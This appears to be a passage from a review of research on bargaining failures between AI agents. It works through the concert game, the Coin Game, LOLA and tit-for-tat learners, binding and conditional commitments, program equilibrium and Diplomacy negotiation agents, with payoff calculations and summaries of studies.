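As before, the sum of payoffs is highest at Bach, the worse-off agent's payoff is highest at Stravinsky, and the product is highest when a fair coin toss decides between them. If the agents go to Bach with probability *q* and to Stravinsky otherwise, A gets 2 + 2*q* on average and B gets 2 − *q*. The product is 4 + 2*q* − 2*q*², which is largest when *q* is one half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, also picks the fair coin toss, since A gets 3 out of a possible 4 and B gets 1.5 out of a possible 2. In the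 repeated game, the agents can take turns instead of tossing a coin.

Choosing between these rules is hard because each has a drawback. Maximizing the sum of rewards, or the reward of the worse-off agent, can give a different result when one agent's rewards are rescaled. Suppose B's developer multiplied all of B's rewards by four, which would not change B's preferences. Bach would then give the two agents 4 and 4, and Stravinsky would give them 2 and 8. The sum rule would now select Stravinsky and the worse-off rule would select Bach, the reverse of their earlier choices. The product and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would still select the coin toss. However, the product rule can leave an agent worse off when there is more to share, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice can change when an outcome that nobody would have picked becomes unavailable.

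Developers can therefore reasonably disagree about some cases, but not all. If one concert were worth 15 to A and 10 to B, and the other were worth 1 to A and 11 to B, no impartial rule would pick the second, even though it is Pareto-optimal and B prefers it.

### Coins to share and coins to take

The second environment adapts the Coin Game, a small grid world from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). In the original, a red agent and a blue agent each earn a point for every coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Cooperation clearly means leaving the other agent's coins alone.

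In the asymmetric version, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at the same time. Both agents must move onto the Cooperation coin simultaneously to collect it, while only the agent whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can collect that one. Always sharing Cooperation coins gives the largest total payoff, but one agent benefits more from them. Under an egalitarian rule, the disadvantaged agent could occasionally take a Disagreement coin without retaliation. An agent can punish its partner by waiting, so that neither collects anything.

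This game combines a bargaining problem with a social dilemma. When an agent sees its partner take a Disagreement coin, it has to decide whether the partner is being greedy or correcting an unequal split, and it cannot tell which from a single coin.

### Two methods that had worked in social dilemmas

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two existing methods. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, LOLA, for agents whose partners are also learning. A LOLA learner accounts for how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns next, whereas an ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

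Let θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> be their expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ<sub>1</sub> in the direction that raises *V*<sub>1</sub> most steeply. The LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take one such step of its own, and raises the reward it expects after that step. Its adjustment is approximately

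δ ∇<sub>θ1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> + δη (∇<sub>θ2</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>T</sup> ∇<sub>θ1</sub>∇<sub>θ2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>

where δ and η are the sizes of the two agents' steps and ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. Everything before the plus sign is the ordinary adjustment. The rest multiplies how much the learner would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how far the learner can influence that change. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, punishing defection makes cooperation more attractive to the partner, so the added term favours punishment even when it brings no immediate reward. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move.

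Each LOLA learner models its partner as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as arrogant, since each learner acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt. LOLA also has no welfare function for choosing among fair outcomes, so the one its learners reach depends on the training run.

The other method extends tit-for-tat to games in which defection is not a single labelled move. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent learns a cooperative policy and a punishing one. It starts by cooperating, and at each step it estimates how much its partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the total gain passes a threshold, the agent punishes for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

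Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation as maximising the sum of payoffs. They assumed that every cooperative policy divides the rewards in the same way, and noted that otherwise the agents would also have to decide how to split the gains, a question they left open. Stastny and colleagues addressed it by letting the developer replace the sum with any welfare function. They used two welfare functions, the plain sum and the sum minus a penalty for the difference between the agents' recent rewards. An earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, explains that these were chosen mainly for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them.

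### Results with familiar and unfamiliar partners

To compare different games, Stastny and colleagues needed a score that did not depend on a single welfare function. For each function *w* in the experiment, they measured how far an outcome had moved from disagreement towards the best outcome under that function. The normalised score is the highest of these fractions:

max<sub>*w*</sub> [*w*(outcome) − *w*(disagreement)] / [*w*(best outcome) − *w*(disagreement)]

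Suppose the experimenter lists two rules, the sum of the agents' payoffs and the payoff of the worse-off agent. Bach scores 1 because it has the highest possible sum, Stravinsky scores 1 because it is best for the worse-off agent, and a mismatch scores 0. The coin toss scores only 0.9 because its sum is 4.5 out of a possible 5. It would score 1 if the list included the product of the payoffs, so the score is neutral only among the rules the experimenter has listed.

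The published paper reports the main results as charts, but the earlier draft gives average payoffs for the concert game. Each LOLA average comes from 40 training runs or 40 randomly chosen pairs of agents from different runs.

| Agents | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same training run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximising the sum, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
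| Tit-for-tat, both maximising the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalising inequality, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalising inequality, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each round has only three possible pairs of payoffs, so how often the agents chose the same concert can be calculated from the average payoffs. LOLA agents from the same run, which had trained together, chose the same concert in about 90% of rounds. Agents from different runs did so in about 45%, which is no better than chance. Two agents that each tossed their own coin would match half the time, with average payoffs of 1.5 and 0.75. Most runs had settled on Bach, on Stravinsky or on taking turns, and these habits are incompatible. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs did cooperate.

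The tit-for-tat agents with different welfare functions got nothing, regardless of which agent had which function. If A penalises inequality and B maximises the sum of payoffs, A holds out for Stravinsky, which B prefers, and B holds out for Bach, which A prefers, so they still never meet.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, it did matter which agent had which welfare function. Pairs with different welfare functions had a normalised score of 0.12 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other. Stastny and colleagues observed that some tit-for-tat agents mistook a partner's attempt to equalise rewards for defection and punished it. This probably explains the gap. The agents clash only if the disadvantaged agent takes Disagreement coins and the advantaged agent treats this as defection. If the advantaged agent's welfare function values equality and the disadvantaged agent's counts only the total reward,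 neither has anything to punish.

The evidence from LOLA in this game is weaker. Nearly all of its agents learned a fairly equal division. Stastny and colleagues labelled the ones slightly closer to the largest total "utilitarian", and pairing agents with different labels did little more harm than pairing agents with the same label. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins. In the concert game, they discarded tit-for-tat agents that were supposed to maximise the sum but had learned the equal outcome. Discarding these agents made pairs with the same welfare function look more reliable than they would be if developers released every agent they trained.

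Separate training can also cause problems in social dilemmas. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), two methods derived from LOLA each scored about 16 against the same method in a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 7 and 5 against each other. Having one obvious way to cooperate makes it easier for separately trained agents to agree, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

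### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues tested a remedy that gives each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one and draws again from the list if its partner seems to be following a different function. It punishes only when its partner's behaviour looks like defection.

The table gives the normalised scores in the asymmetric Coin Game. The rows show what one agent accepts and the columns what its partner accepts.

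| | Sum only | Equality only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If either agent in the worst pairing accepts both functions, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no function in common. An agent whose list contains only the sum draws the sum every time, and its partner keeps returning to equality. Taking turns might have been tolerable to both, but neither could propose it because it wasn't the best outcome under either agent's function.

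The remedy also depends on distinguishing honest disagreement from defection. These agents can attempt this because they know each other's rewards and can work out how an agent following each listed function would act. A selfish agent could exploit this by acting as though it followed whichever listed function gave it the highest reward.

### Why flexibility invites exploitation

The earlier draft illustrates the downside of flexibility with a simpler procedure. Before playing, the agents announce their lists. If the lists overlap, the agents draw a function at random from the overlap and follow it. Otherwise, each follows its own preferred function. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

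| | B accepts only the sum | B accepts only equality | B accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts only the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A accepts only equality | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A accepts either | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When both agents are flexible, A averages 3 and B averages 1.5. If B is flexible, A can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by accepting only the sum. If A is flexible, B can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by accepting only equality. If both developers reason this way, both agents get nothing.

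A developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other side to do. Insisting gives A a higher expected payoff than flexibility only if A thinks the chance that B will insist is below one in three, and the same threshold holds for B. If each insists exactly a third of the time, neither can do better by changing its plan, and both get nothing in one encounter in nine. When both agents value the two concerts equally, neither gives anything up by accepting either concert, so the problem disappears.

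Stastny and colleagues also derived a limit on how well unexploitable agents can do when they disagree. Suppose A follows the sum and B follows equality, and each policy belongs to a Nash equilibrium. B's policy comes from an equilibrium in which A gets 2 by going along. If A could get more than 2 from B by insisting on Bach, going along would not have been A's best reply, so A gets at most 2. By the same reasoning B gets at most 1. To reach those payoffs, the agents would have to attend Bach together a third of the time, attend Stravinsky together a third of the time, and miss each other in the remaining third. Even the most accommodating agents that cannot be exploited would therefore waste a third of the concerts. (Stastny and colleagues state the limit for any two welfare functions, but this argument supports it only when each agent follows the function that favours it.)

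The earlier draft compares such agents to an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a house buyer whose board has authorised at most $16,000 faces a seller who must ask for $19,000. Training can commit an agent in the same way, and the Center on Long-Term Risk presents these games as a natural source of incompatible commitments. But the developers, rather than the agents, make these commitments, perhaps without noticing, when they choose a welfare function.

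Developers could instead agree on a welfare function before training. Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* proposed that they also agree on how their agents will learn to maximise it, and that each agent should punish a partner that departs from the plan. This would remove the disagreement if developers accepted it. But the choice of function determines who gets more, so the developers would have to bargain over it. Stastny and colleagues also expected full coordination to become impractical as systems grow more complex.

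### What the environments leave out

The two environments have a clear disagreement outcome, several efficient deals and separately trained agents, but no private information. Both methods, as Stastny and colleagues used them, rely on knowing the other agent's rewards, and all the agents learn from the same correct model of the game. The agents also cannot sign enforceable contracts.

Hidden rewards would make even a shared welfare function hard to apply, because an agent could gain by lying about its rewards. If both agents had agreed to maximise the sum of their rewards, B could claim that Stravinsky was worth 4 to it instead of 2, which would raise Stravinsky's apparent total to 6, above Bach's 5. If they had agreed to help the worse-off agent, A could claim that Stravinsky was worth only 0.5 to it, which would make Bach seem fairer.

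*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) relaxes the assumption that agents share the same knowledge of the game, but only for agents that want the same outcome. Some pairs still failed to coordinate by the final step. Nobody appears to have combined this uncertainty about shared knowledge with the conflicting preferences of the concert game.

### Later tests, mostly with language models

No direct replication of these experiments seems to have appeared. The closest test in a standard collection is the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which includes partners trained to be stubborn or to alternate. An agent does best against a stubborn partner by giving way, so those scenarios reward flexibility without measuring how easily others could exploit it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies LOLA's idea to language models. Of its four games, Chicken is the closest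 to bargaining, but it is symmetric and gives developers less reason to disagree about fairness.

Language models often fail to coordinate even in the symmetric concert game. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents risks from AI as short stories with the payoffs of standard games. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each played against themselves. They reached an outcome with the highest total payoff in 80% of pure coordination games but in only 47% of games with the structure of the concert game, about what independent coin tosses would achieve. The averages for individual models ranged from 23% to 68%. Because the games are symmetric, maximising the sum of the payoffs, the lowest payoff or the product leads to the same outcomes in the concert scenarios. The failures therefore come from difficulty choosing between two equally good outcomes, and different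 ideas of fairness could only add to that difficulty.

Repeated play sometimes helps agents coordinate. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that every model it tested coordinated better in later rounds. Results also depend on the partner. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 did well with partners that always chose the same option, but badly with one that alternated between the two players' preferred options.

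Agreement between language models may also come from a convention unrelated to fairness. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open-weight models play 50 rounds of a game in which opera favoured one player and football the other. When the models answered without reasoning first, the pairs that coordinated settled on opera almost every time, although the player favoured by football had access to its own payoffs. When they reasoned step by step, that player began to press for football and coordination became less reliable. The prompt listed opera first, so the models may have been choosing whichever option came first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) controls for this with a second version of the game that swaps which option favours which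 player.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired different models with each other, and found that the outcome still depended on which seat a model occupied. Their main measure compares how often each player chose each option with the frequencies in an equilibrium. It cannot distinguish two players that switch between the options together from two that switch out of step and never choose the same one, because both pairs choose each option half the time. A test of bargaining has to record whether the choices matched in each round.

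For a language model, people are more independent partners than other language models, which may share much of its training data. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) used recorded human choices in a game where two players divide disks on a board without communicating. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, each loses a fifth of its value. Every division without a contested disk is an equilibrium, so a game with ten disks has 1,024 equilibria. The open-weight model GPT-oss-120B did about as well against the human choices as a cooperative player would.

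A closer successor to the 2021 experiments would give models from different developers the game with payoffs of either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. Some pairs would receive the same welfare function and others different ones, with seats and labels shuffled between games. If only the pairs with different functions failed, the cause would be normative disagreement. If all pairs failed equally often, the cause would be ordinary miscoordination of the kind Cobben and colleagues found.

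## Games with binding commitment moves

In the concert game, training tied each agent to a welfare function before it met its partner. In other games, commitment is a move: an agent can choose to bind itself, and the rules then enforce that choice. Such a move can secure a deal that one side would otherwise break later, which would solve the commitment problem that shifting power creates. It can also let a player lock in a demand before hearing the other side's, and if both players do this, they may rule out every deal. Learning research has mostly studied commitment as a way to secure deals.

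### Two players who may each demand seven

A and B are dividing a prize worth 10. Before they bargain, each may make a binding commitment to take at least 7, without seeing whether the other does the same. If neither commits, they split the prize evenly. If only one commits, the other's best option is to take the remaining 3. If both commit, their demands add up to 14 and neither gets anything.

| | B commits | B stays flexible |
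|---|---|---|
| A commits | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| A stays flexible | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

In two of the equilibria, one player commits and the other gives way, and in a third both choose at random. If B commits with probability *p*, A earns an average of 7(1 − *p*) by committing and 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) by staying flexible. These are equal when *p* is 0.4. If both players commit with this probability, they both commit in 16% of encounters and get nothing. Each player averages 4.2, compared with the 5 each would get if commitment were impossible.

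If the binding demand is *d* instead of 7, the same calculation gives *p* = (*d* − 5)/5.

| Binding demand | Probability that each commits | Encounters that fail | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 64% | 1.8 |

### Why a bargainer would take the risk

Thomas Schelling argued in a 1956 essay on bargaining that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the freedom to concede. If A and B are dividing 10 units and B can see that A cannot accept less than 7, B has to choose between 3 and nothing. Either side can gain by being the only one to use this tactic, so both have a reason to try it.

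This does not explain why two rational players would clash, since neither would commit if it knew that the other's commitment would hold. Vincent Crawford's 1982 theory of disagreement attributes the clash to uncertainty about how firm a commitment will be. Each player announces a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. A player may therefore make a tough demand in the hope that it would lose a lot by backing down and its opponent would lose little. The talks fail when both would lose too much by backing down.

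Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen later studied a model in which trying to commit has a small cost and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and B tries to claim the whole prize of 10. If B's attempt succeeds, A gets nothing whatever it does. If B's attempt fails, A gets 10 if its own attempt to claim everything succeeded and 5 otherwise. Trying to commit earns A 0.95 on average, before the small cost, compared with 0.5 for staying flexible. B faces the same choice, so both try, and 81% of encounters end in conflict because both attempts succeed. Ellingsen and Miettinen showed that when *q* is below 1, conflict with probability *q*² is the only outcome left after the players repeatedly rule out every strategy that is always worse than another.

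This result is so bleak because the players demand everything. A binding demand of 7 would give the opponent a reason to yield, since giving way would be worth 3. If B always tried to commit, A would then try only if *q* were below 0.4.

Commitments can also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) lets each commitment last for a random time, after which the player can make a new one. This leads to a war of attrition, in which the inefficiency is delay. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) makes the strength of a commitment depend on the demands themselves, because the penalty for conceding grows with the size of the concession. If the players are dividing 10 and B has demanded 7, B has to give up 6 to meet a demand of 9 from A but only 3 to meet a demand of 6. A larger demand therefore makes the other side less willing to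 concede. Some equilibria in this model involve delay, but players who know each other well agree at once.

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies bargaining among more than two players, who can declare that they will reject any proposal below a chosen threshold. There is always an inefficient equilibrium when agreement has to be unanimous, but every equilibrium is efficient when a majority is enough, presumably because the other players can leave out anyone who demands too much.

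### Plans that bind only when everyone accepts

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Markov Commitment Game, a learning environment in which agents can commit to a joint plan. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the combined plan. If everyone accepts, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, all the agents choose their actions freely.

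Their first game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given in the first section. An agent can safely propose to cooperate, because it can reject the plan if its partner proposes to defect. Both then defect, so the partner gains nothing by proposing to defect. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, and learners that start there may never find the better outcome.

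The learning method, differentiable commitment learning, gives each agent separate neural networks for proposing, accepting and acting alone. Each agent also learns to estimate its own future reward from any combination of actions, so it can compare a proposed plan with what would happen without one. When it adjusts its proposals, it accounts for how a change would affect the other agents' chances of accepting. Acceptance is a yes-or-no choice with no usable gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation during training. In one version the agents have access to each other's networks, and in the other they estimate them from behaviour.

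Zhu and colleagues also tested a version with an extra constraint. For every agent *i*, it requires

E[*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *m*)] ≥ E[*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*)]

where *Q*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's estimated future reward in situation *s*, *m* is the proposed plan and *a* is what the agents would do independently. Training penalises a proposal that would leave any agent worse off than having no plan. Zhu and colleagues describe their agents as self-interested, since they can still reject any plan. But the penalty makes an agent's proposals respond to other agents' losses even when its own reward does not, so the constrained agents have some help in finding acceptable deals.

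The new method was compared with three others: independent learners that could not commit, learners that could sign contracts to transfer rewards, and learners advised by a mediator that tried to maximise the total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new method reached mutual cooperation. The best mediator came second, and the independent and contract learners ended in mutual defection. The new method also did best in a game on a row of four squares, where an agent that advances gains reward but makes the other lose twice as much.

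The most interesting case for bargaining is a repeated game in which one player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No single round offers a deal that benefits both, so Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to plans covering several rounds, and the agents learned to take turns. Unequal turns can also benefit both players. Over 16 rounds, both gain if one is favoured in 6 to 10 of them, with totals ranging from 2 and 14 to 14 and 2. The agents had learned together, so their success does not show that they could settle a dispute over who gets the extra turns.

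### Whether the agents can make harmful demands

An agent in this environment can propose a plan that favours itself, but it cannot commit unilaterally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents accept plans in which they defect while their partner cooperates, and reject the reverse. If both propose to defect, they are free to choose again, so the device can secure cooperation without producing incompatible commitments.

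One-sided proposals still affect who gains. In the last experiment, groups of up to ten agents decided whether to contribute to a common pool that grows by half. More than 99% of plans won unanimous acceptance in groups of every size, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method copes well with larger groups. The total gains suggest something less cooperative. The table compares them with two calculated values, assuming that each agent contributes either one unit or nothing and that the pool is shared equally. (The printed formula leaves out the sharing, but without it contributing would always pay.)

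| Agents | Reported total gain | Total gain if all contribute | Fewest contributors who still profit | Total gain with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.659 | 5.0 | 7 | 3.5 |

The reported gains are close to the last column. In the group of five, it seems that one agent usually proposed to contribute nothing and the other four accepted because each still gained 0.2 from the plan. The free rider gained 1.2. The others could refuse its demand only by giving up their own gains. This is an inference from averages, and the individual plans could show otherwise. If it is right, agents can use proposals to claim a larger share even where they cannot make one-sided commitments, and they can agree more than 99% of the time yet still lose a fifth or more of the possible gains.

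The economist Ludovic Renou proposed a different class of commitment game that is closer to Schelling's problem. Each player first restricts itself to some of its available actions, whatever the others do, and then everyone plays. Zhu and colleagues chose a different device because, they note, such one-sided commitments cannot bring about mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Renou's version would be the better starting point for studying clashing demands.

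### Deals that cannot be undone

A long negotiation may consist of many small binding deals, each of which changes what remains to be decided. Benac and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark around such sequences, drawing on interviews with humanitarian negotiators. Each player has a list of actions it can promise to take, and promises are permanent. Sets of promised actions fulfil goals, which different players may like or dislike. Some goals are partly fulfilled by part of the set, while others count only when the whole set is promised. Players receive rewards only at the end.

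The order of deals in such a game can greatly affect how much a player concedes. Suppose A needs actions from both B and C to reach a goal worth 10 to A, and gives up 3 to win B's promise. A cannot take back that concession, so it would now give C up to 10 to complete the goal, for a total of up to 13. If A had approached both before conceding anything, it would have given them no more than 10 in total.

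The main tests used ten players and fifteen goals. The players took turns choosing a partner and offering a deal, and everyone knew everyone else's preferences. To judge an unfinished set of promises, a player must estimate how the game will end. Benac and colleagues compared three simple rules for doing this. Under the first, a player considers only the payoff it would get if the game stopped immediately. Under an optimistic rule, it assumes that the goals it likes will be fulfilled anyway, so it is wary of new promises that could do harm. Under a pessimistic rule, it assumes that others will carry out credible threats, so it secures gains early.

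The table shows the change in the players' total payoff compared with a baseline in which they chose promises without negotiating. It covers large games in which the players' interests were often opposed.

| Rule | Mixed goals | Mostly harmful goals | Mostly harmful goals, with traps | Mostly beneficial goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate payoff | +14.5 | +5.7 | −12.8 | +46.9 |
| Optimistic | −14.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 | −260.5 |
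| Pessimistic | −34.1 | −185.8 | −196.6 | +53.7 |

The traps are offers that look attractive at first but lead to large losses once other promises complete a harmful goal. No rule worked best everywhere. The −260.5 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 240. In five larger games that Benac and colleagues derived from position papers for a climate negotiation exercise, the pessimistic rule did best, with an average improvement of 26.6.

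On games with mixed goals, agents trained with either of two general reinforcement-learning methods did about 45 points worse than with no negotiation. Each result has a standard error of about 26, so the size of the harm is unclear, but neither shows any sign that the agents learned to negotiate well. When the reward comes only at the end, an agent gets little information about which of its many promises was the mistake.

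These losses may not be bargaining failures as defined here, because the score is the sum of all payoffs and can fall when one player loses more than the others gain. The benchmark also cannot produce Schelling's clash, since players can promise to do things but cannot bind themselves to refuse a deal, and all possible promises are compatible. The danger is that a player will bind itself too early or to the wrong thing.

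### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Making commitments conditional is one way to avoid the clashes that rigid commitments can cause. In the worked game, A could submit a program that splits the prize evenly if B has submitted the same program, and otherwise demands 7. Each player gets 5 if B submits the same program, but otherwise B gets at most 3. Neither player gains by switching from the shared program, so the even split is an equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, known as program equilibrium, in 2004.

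*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended it to private information. In its example, a country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point. In the earlier example of hidden strength, a prize of 100 was at stake and a fight was worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to A. Suppose a surprise attack on the weak point would reduce B's payoff by 15. If a strong B allows the inspection and A then offers only the 60 that B would get from war, B ends up with 45 after the attack. B therefore refuses inspection, and A, which thinks B is probably weak, makes an offer that a strong B rejects.

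A conditional device lets B admit the inspectors only if A has bound itself not to attack and to offer, say, 70 to a B that proves strong. A then gets 30 and B gets 70, each 10 more than from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others joined to punish it. This includes efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out when buyers and sellers can lie about their values. Here, a player can stay silent but cannot disclose anything false.

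The proof assumes that the players submit their devices at the same time, know how likely each possible type of player is, and share a source of random numbers. It also assumes that each device can tell exactly which devices the others have chosen. The devices in the proof cooperate only if the other devices are exactly the ones expected, so even a harmless difference in code would trigger punishment.

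DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a more tolerant program that simulates its counterpart and responds to what it would do. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε, each cooperates without running the simulation. This makes them slightly exploitable. When ε is 1%, a player that departs from the plan can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

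In practice, a developer would have to prove that the code it shared controls its agent. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an agent may change its code after inspection. The code might also reveal the secret that the agent wanted to disclose only conditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed system that reports only what the devices permit, but they acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are as transparent as their theory requires. They also warn that independently trained agents may be unable to read each other's commitments.

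Even with perfect transparency, the players would still have to settle on a deal. In the worked game, conditional programs can support 7 and 3, 3 and 7, or any split in between. If A's program insists on 6 and 4 while B's insists on 4 and 6, and each punishes a mismatch by demanding 7, both players get nothing because their conditions conflict, as their demands did before. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise this difficulty and propose that developers coordinate on the outcome or make their devices flexible, but flexibility brings back the exploitation problem from the concert game.

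*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) proposes another remedy, in which players commit over several rounds to payments that depend on how they play. With full information, this can achieve improvements that a single round of unlimited commitments sometimes cannot. Whether it would work with private information remains open.

### What an environment for clashing commitments still needs

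A testbed for Schelling's problem could be very small. The worked game would be enough, as long as the agents choose whether to commit and the program enforces their choice.

The game's designer would first have to decide when the agents commit. If A always moves first and B can see the result, A commits, B takes 3, and there are no failures. Clashes can occur only if the agents move simultaneously, or if they can choose when to move and may act before learning what the other has done. Letting them choose when to move would also show whether they race to commit first.

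Collins notes in *Strategic moves and commitment* that a commitment has to be visible and irreversible to be effective. If B cannot see A's commitment, moving first gives A no advantage, and the game is the same as if they had moved at the same time. An experimenter could separately vary the probability that a commitment is visible and the probability that it holds, which would test Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction about unreliable commitments.

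A clash also has to be worse for each player than giving way. If the binding demand were for the whole prize, an agent facing it would get nothing whether or not it yielded, so it would have no reason to learn to yield. Adding a penalty for clashes gives the experimenter more control. If each player loses *k* when both hold firm, the probability of committing in the mixed equilibrium of the worked game becomes 2/(5 + *k*). Raising *k* from 0 to 5 cuts this probability from 40% to 20% and the frequency of clashes from 16% to 4%. Each clash then wastes 20 points instead of 10, but the average loss per encounter falls from 1.6 points to 0.8. Real learners may not follow this pattern, since they have to go through some clashes before they learn to avoid them.

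Self-play could hide the problem completely, because one agent may learn to always commit and its partner to always yield. Suppose the agent in A's position learns to commit in half of all training runs, and the agent in B's position does in the other half. If the experimenter then pairs agents from different runs at random, both agents will always commit in a quarter of the pairs, and those pairs will get nothing.

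## Diplomacy: agreements that can be broken

In the commitment games, the program enforced any agreement the agents signed. Players of the board game Diplomacy also make agreements often, but the rules let them break any of them. Computer scientists have written programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s, and the game has become one of the best-studied settings for negotiation between artificial agents.

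### Seven powers and no way to bind them

Each of seven players controls a European power in the early twentieth century. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first player to hold 18 of them wins. A power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. Twice each game year, the players talk in private and then write orders for their units, and all orders take effect at the same time. An attacker usually needs support from a second unit to dislodge a defender, and that unit may belong to another player.

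Suppose A and B each have a 14% chance of winning. If they attack a third power together, each chance rises to 18%. If A instead attacks B while B keeps the agreement, A's chance rises to 22% and B's falls to 8%. If both break it, each chance returns to 14%. Whatever the other does, each does better by breaking the agreement, so they face a commitment problem. Conquest makes the problem worse because every captured centre can supply another unit, much as the Golan Heights strengthen whoever holds them.

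Staying at 14% is a bargaining failure for A and B, but it benefits the other five players, whose combined chance of winning is 72% instead of 64%. As Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues point out in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), every outcome of the standard game is Pareto-optimal, because one player can gain only at another's expense. Bargaining problems therefore exist within groups of players but not among all seven. B may also refuse A's offer simply because C made a better one.

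### Contracts for the next turn

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied how artificial players could make such deals and what would happen if they broke them. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, started with agents that played without talking. These agents had learned by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. One neural network suggested moves, and another estimated each player's chance of winning. They froze both networks and added a negotiation stage before each turn.

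A contract restricts what two players may do in the coming turn. In one example, Red may not move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move another from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move a unit from Brest to Gascony.

The first of two protocols allows only peace contracts. If two players both propose peace, neither may attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. An agent decides whether to propose peace by simulating the next turn with and without the contract and comparing its chances of winning.

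Under the second protocol, a contract between two players fixes every order they will give. Each player may offer one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from those it has offered or received. A contract takes effect only if both players choose it, so a greedy offer is likely to lose to a fairer one.

A turn allows at least 10<sup>21</sup> legal actions, far too many to check, so the agent samples promising moves for both sides. It scores each combination by the product of the two players' gains over having no deal, as in the Nash bargaining solution. Estimating those gains is complicated because a player who doesn't sign this deal may sign another. Suppose one contract would add 3 percentage points to A's chance of winning and 1 to B's, while a second would add 2 to each. The second scores higher, with a product of 4 against 3. But if B could gain 1.5 points from a deal with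 C, B would refuse the first contract, and the second would gain B only half a point more than the deal with C. The agent simulates such rival deals and adjusts its estimates.

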